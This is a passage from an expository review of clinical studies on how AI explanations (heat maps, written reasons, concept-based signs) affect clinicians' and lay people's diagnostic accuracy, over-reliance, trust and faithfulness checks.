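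- **Wrong finding, good explanation.** The reasons contain mostly true statements about the X-ray, which make the mistake harder to notice.

The last combination was the most harmful. Participants who saw this kind of text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong finding than those who saw no explanation. In one case, the programme wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, and its explanations, which the radiologists had rated highly, led participants to agree. Checking that the stated facts are true will not reveal such a mistake, because the error is in inferring the diagnosis from them. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray can be real but have a different cause.

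Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in 623 people without medical training, who each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A programme gave them its answer and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. When the programme was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the written explanation and 8.6 with no explanation. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and 14.6 with no explanation.

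The text still did better overall because the programme was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. Compared with the bare answer, the text added 4.8 points on the photographs the programme got right and subtracted 6.5 on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the bare answer would be better for any programme that was right less than about 58% of the time.

One mistake shows how the written explanations could mislead. The programme classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, with the explanation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and anyone could see it in the photograph, but a lay person would probably not know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or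 unclearly.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

The 153 primary care physicians in the same study had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from a very wide range of skin conditions, with up to three guesses. Without help, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. The bare output raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7.

Zewe reported for MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages in the trial, but the physicians' 8.1-point drop with the text explanation was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better).

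The diagnosis and the explanation also came from different programmes. One neural network classified the photograph, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, then wrote reasons for the result. This arrangement has the weakest connection between the explanation and the calculation behind the diagnosis. The trial therefore measures how a well-written argument affects a reader, and it cannot show whether physicians would benefit from the network's actual reasons.

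Xu and colleagues also report that wrong outputs hardly affected the physicians, whichever explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall. However, their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall very far. Suppose a physician mistakes Lyme disease for ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema because the programme wrongly suggests it. She has followed a wrong output, but her score stays at zero. In the lay study, where people began at about 70%, the same behaviour would have lowered their scores considerably.

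The researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians to try to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the programme was wrong, and found a higher proportion of deferential participants among the students. But this measure also counts people who reject the programme's answer and then guess wrongly. A physician who ignored the programme and had an 11.5% chance of naming each disease would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of failing on two photographs and so being counted as deferential. Some of the difference between students and physicians could therefore reflect their knowledge of skin diseases rather than their willingness to follow the programme.

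It remains plausible that experts resist bad explanations better than non-experts, because they can compare the stated reasons with what they already know. A trial to test this would have to record how often each group adopted the programme's specific wrong answer, preferably on cases that the experts could usually diagnose without help.

### Radiologists and written reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or more CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

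The group that received the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help and 7.2 points higher than the group with the brief answer. This is one of the strongest results in favour of written explanations for specialists, but several details weaken it.

GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave a brief answer. A radiologist who copied every answer would therefore have gained 5 percentage points in accuracy without reading any of the reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The effect was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally correct in every format, but they point out that this restriction discards the cases where the advice could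 make the most difference.

The margin over the brief answer was also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the estimate stayed at about 7 points but was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The abstract credits the reasoning with helping physicians "identify and correct potential errors". The acceptance figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses:

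| Format of the advice | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Five likeliest diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

The results are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated advice with correct explanations from advice with incorrect ones. Compared with the brief answer, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists accept more right diagnoses but did not make them reject more wrong ones. That is still a benefit, and the radiologists did not show the rise in over-reliance that the lay people did. In the table for the invented pneumonia programme, this corresponds to an improvement in the first row and no change in the second.

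The list's poor result is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist can mistake five named options for a complete set and stop searching for a sixth. A list without reasoning for each entry also gives her little help in choosing among them.

### Two melanoma studies with different results

The two melanoma studies used closely related programmes that named signs dermatologists look for, such as thick branching lines or an off-centre area without structure, and outlined them on an enlarged image of the skin. In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone (66.2% accuracy), then with the programme's diagnoses (72.3%), and finally with its explanations as well (73.2%). The last rise was not statistically significant. Fifty-two clinicians improved with the explanations, 34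 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

The clinicians agreed with the programme somewhat more often once they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. When the programme was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 11 points. It is therefore only weak evidence of over-reliance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

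In the 2025 study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each with the programme's diagnosis, and later diagnosed the same images with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a benefit and the earlier one did not:

- The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis. In 2024, participants also had to rate their confidence and their trust for every image.
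- The classifier was more accurate, at 86.5% on the researchers' own test images compared with 81%.
- The screen displayed only the sign of which the programme was most confident. The earlier version displayed every sign it had detected, including doubtful ones, which may have been confusing.

Seeing the same images a second time may also have helped. The study cannot rule this out, because no group examined the images again without explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are known to remember medical images poorly, but the research they cite is about radiology. A dermatologist can also improve on a second attempt without remembering the first, for instance because she has had more practice with the programme.

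Some of the improvement may also have come from greater agreement with a programme that was usually right. In the eye-tracking analysis of 753 assessments, dermatologists agreed with the programme 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. Their eye movements suggest that they did not simply defer to it. They fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the programme than when they agreed, both without explanations (an average of 19.6 compared with 14.2) and with them (22.7 compared with 16.7). They evidently looked harder at disputed cases, but eye tracking could not show whether they were checking the stated sign or looking for a reason to reject it.

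### Expertise

Differences in expertise explain only some of the conflict between the trials. Persuasive text led lay people into errors, while radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning accepted no more wrong advice than those who read a brief answer. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray study fell between these groups in expertise, with some training in reading X-rays but no specialisation in radiology, and they were misled when the text was factually good.

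The pattern is less consistent among doctors. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), while those who rarely did so tended to lose accuracy. The 2025 study found no such relationship, perhaps because it measured years as a dermatologist instead of familiarity with the technique.

In the insulin study by He and colleagues, the less experienced doctors benefited more. Four junior and four senior clinicians recommended doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared their doses with those chosen by an expert panel. When the clinicians saw the programme's dose and its explanation, the juniors' doses were significantly closer to the panel's than without any help, while the seniors' were about as close either way. Scrambling the explanations also harmed the juniors' performance most.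 Lack of knowledge could explain both results, because people who know less have more to learn from a good explanation and are less able to recognise a bad one. With four people in each group, the results could also be due to individual differences.

### Explanations that clinicians can check

The trials also differ in how easily a clinician can compare the explanation with the patient. In the chest X-ray study, text combined with a heat map did best when correct findings had good explanations and wrong findings had poor ones. Participants were then 6.3 percentage points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with the text alone. A plausible reason is that the text names something to look for and the map shows where to look, so a reader who finds nothing there has a reason to doubt the output.

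Senoner and colleagues may have found a benefit from heat maps alone for a similar reason. In 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw heat maps performed 4.7 points better than those who saw only the AI's output. The radiologists were looking for lung lesions, and one who knows where to look can often see for herself whether there is a lesion. A heat map is less useful for deciding between two diseases that affect the same part of the lung.

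In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Several studies linked explanations that use similar cases or named medical concepts to both better decisions and better opinions of the programme. Feature attributions more often improved only the opinions. The reviewers call the field "methodologically fragile", and they excluded 90 other papers in which no health professional had evaluated the explanations. The comparison is therefore tentative, but a doctor can check a named feature, such as "branching lines at the upper edge", more easily than a red patch.

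The chest X-ray study also shows how an explanation can help someone catch an error even when its faithfulness is doubtful. Wrong findings generally came with less accurate explanations, presumably because the language component had no real evidence to describe, so a poor explanation was a useful warning. That warning would be lost with a language model skilled enough to find true and relevant facts in support of almost any diagnosis. Explanations could then become less useful for catching errors, even if each sentence became more accurate.

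### Who decides first

Clinicians might be less likely to follow a wrong output if they had to make their own diagnosis before seeing it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two sequences. Some made a diagnosis alone and then saw the programme's answer. Others saw the answer first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Xu and colleagues recommend the first sequence, and Columbia DBMI and Zewe both present the effect of order as a main finding.

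The evidence that people defer more when the programme's answer comes first is modest. Final accuracy was practically the same in both sequences, for lay people and for physicians. The proportion of "deferential" lay people was on average 8.4 points higher when the programme's answer came first, but this was not significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who read the written explanation. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and sequence, about 19 in each, so this increase corresponds to roughly four physicians. It also depends on the same measure, which counts independent wrong guesses as deference.

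Spitzer and colleagues cite research that favours the opposite sequence. Suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Both findings could be true, because early advice has more influence and so helps more when it is right and harms more when it is wrong. An accurate programme could then produce better results if doctors see its suggestions first, even though they would catch fewer of its mistakes. If a doctor is reviewing the output mainly to catch mistakes, it is safer to ask for her diagnosis first.

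In both melanoma studies, clinicians always saw the AI's outputs on their own before they saw the explanations, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison. Kayser and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the four conditions for each participant.

### Trust, confidence and preference

Clinicians usually view explanations more favourably than the effects on their decisions warrant. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the programme by 18%, but barely changed their accuracy. Their trust also depended heavily on whether the programme agreed with them. They rated it about 7.6 on a ten-point scale when it did and 4.8 when it did not. They trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with those they had given, as one would expect if they were judging plausibility.

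In the insulin study, the clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without help to 7.8 with the programme's dose and 8.5 with the explanation. The explanation did not significantly improve their doses compared with the dose recommendation alone.

On average, participants in the chest X-ray study liked the written text best and the heat maps least, although the text led them to accept more wrong findings than the heat maps did. They estimated that the programme with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, when both were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its doctors which version to buy would probably have chosen the one that was worst for catching errors. The text also raised the average time per X-ray from 36 to 43 seconds.

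Clinicians can also be equally satisfied with explanations that mislead them at different rates. The radiologists who received GPT-4's advice found the three formats about equally helpful, even though they followed wrong advice more than twice as often with the list of five as with the other two.

A more encouraging result is that primary care physicians who read the written explanation had confidence that matched their accuracy better than that of physicians without any help (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). A doctor with better-matched confidence is more likely to be unsure when her diagnosis is wrong, and can then ask a dermatologist. This could help patients even if the explanation did not improve her first diagnosis, but the trial did not let physicians refer patients.

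### Which trials measured faithfulness

Few of these trials tested whether the explanations described what the programme had done. The most direct test was in the 2024 melanoma study, where Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that their heat maps marked as important and measured how much the programme's output changed (a form of ablation test). The signs listed on the screen were also directly connected to the diagnosis, as in other concept bottleneck models, because the programme diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma signs.

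For the 2025 study, the researchers gave the network a separate output for the diagnosis, so that it could also learn from images on which nobody had marked the signs. This made the classifier more accurate, but the sign shown on the screen no longer necessarily determined the diagnosis. It was this version, with the looser connection between sign and diagnosis, that improved dermatologists' accuracy. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to this change, but they don't support the idea that more faithful explanations automatically lead to better decisions.

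The other trials mostly did not measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate factual correctness, which they distinguish from faithfulness. Xu and colleagues had dermatologists rate how correct and informative each explanation was, which is also a judgement about medicine. Spitzer and colleagues used a language model's stated reasoning and acknowledge evidence that such reasoning can be unfaithful.

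The insulin study shows how making explanations more plausible can make them less faithful. In that study, He and colleagues used a variant of Shapley values that also scores pairs of findings. When doctors objected to an explanation, the researchers added a constraint that pushed the scores towards agreement with medical knowledge. For one patient, staff had halved the lunchtime dose from 6 to 3 units the day before, and blood glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason to give less insulin. Because that is medically wrong, the constraint changed it to a reason to give more.

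If the original score was only an error in the explanation method, the constraint was an improvement. But if the network did lower the dose in response to the combination, the constraint hid a dangerous fault without changing the network. After several rounds of such corrections, the ten highest-ranked items covered 80.6% of the findings that experts considered most important, up from 58.6%. The researchers also shuffled each input's values among patients to see how much the network depended on it, and the results broadly agreed with their rankings. This is a useful check on which inputs matter in general, but it would not reveal that an explanation had the direction of an effect wrong for one patient.

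Their experiment with faulty explanations comes closest to testing whether an explanation's content matters. For ten cases, they shuffled the findings and their scores, and experts confirmed that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians, unaware of this, lost some or all of the benefit of the real explanations, and some did worse than before. The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so part of the loss may have been in confidence. Still, the clinicians had evidently read and responded to the explanations.

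However, the scrambled explanations were implausible as well as unfaithful, so a clinician could in principle have recognised them as nonsense. An explanation that is unfaithful but medically convincing, like "pus on the left tonsil", is more dangerous. To find out whether faithfulness itself helps clinicians, researchers would need two sets of explanations for the same outputs, equally convincing to doctors on average, only one of which passed ablation tests. They would have to include enough mistakes caused by shortcuts and count how often clinicians accepted them. They would also have to count the correct outputs that clinicians rejected, because a clinician who read the faithful explanation "wooden spatula" would probably dismiss the diagnosis for every patient, including those who did have strep throat.
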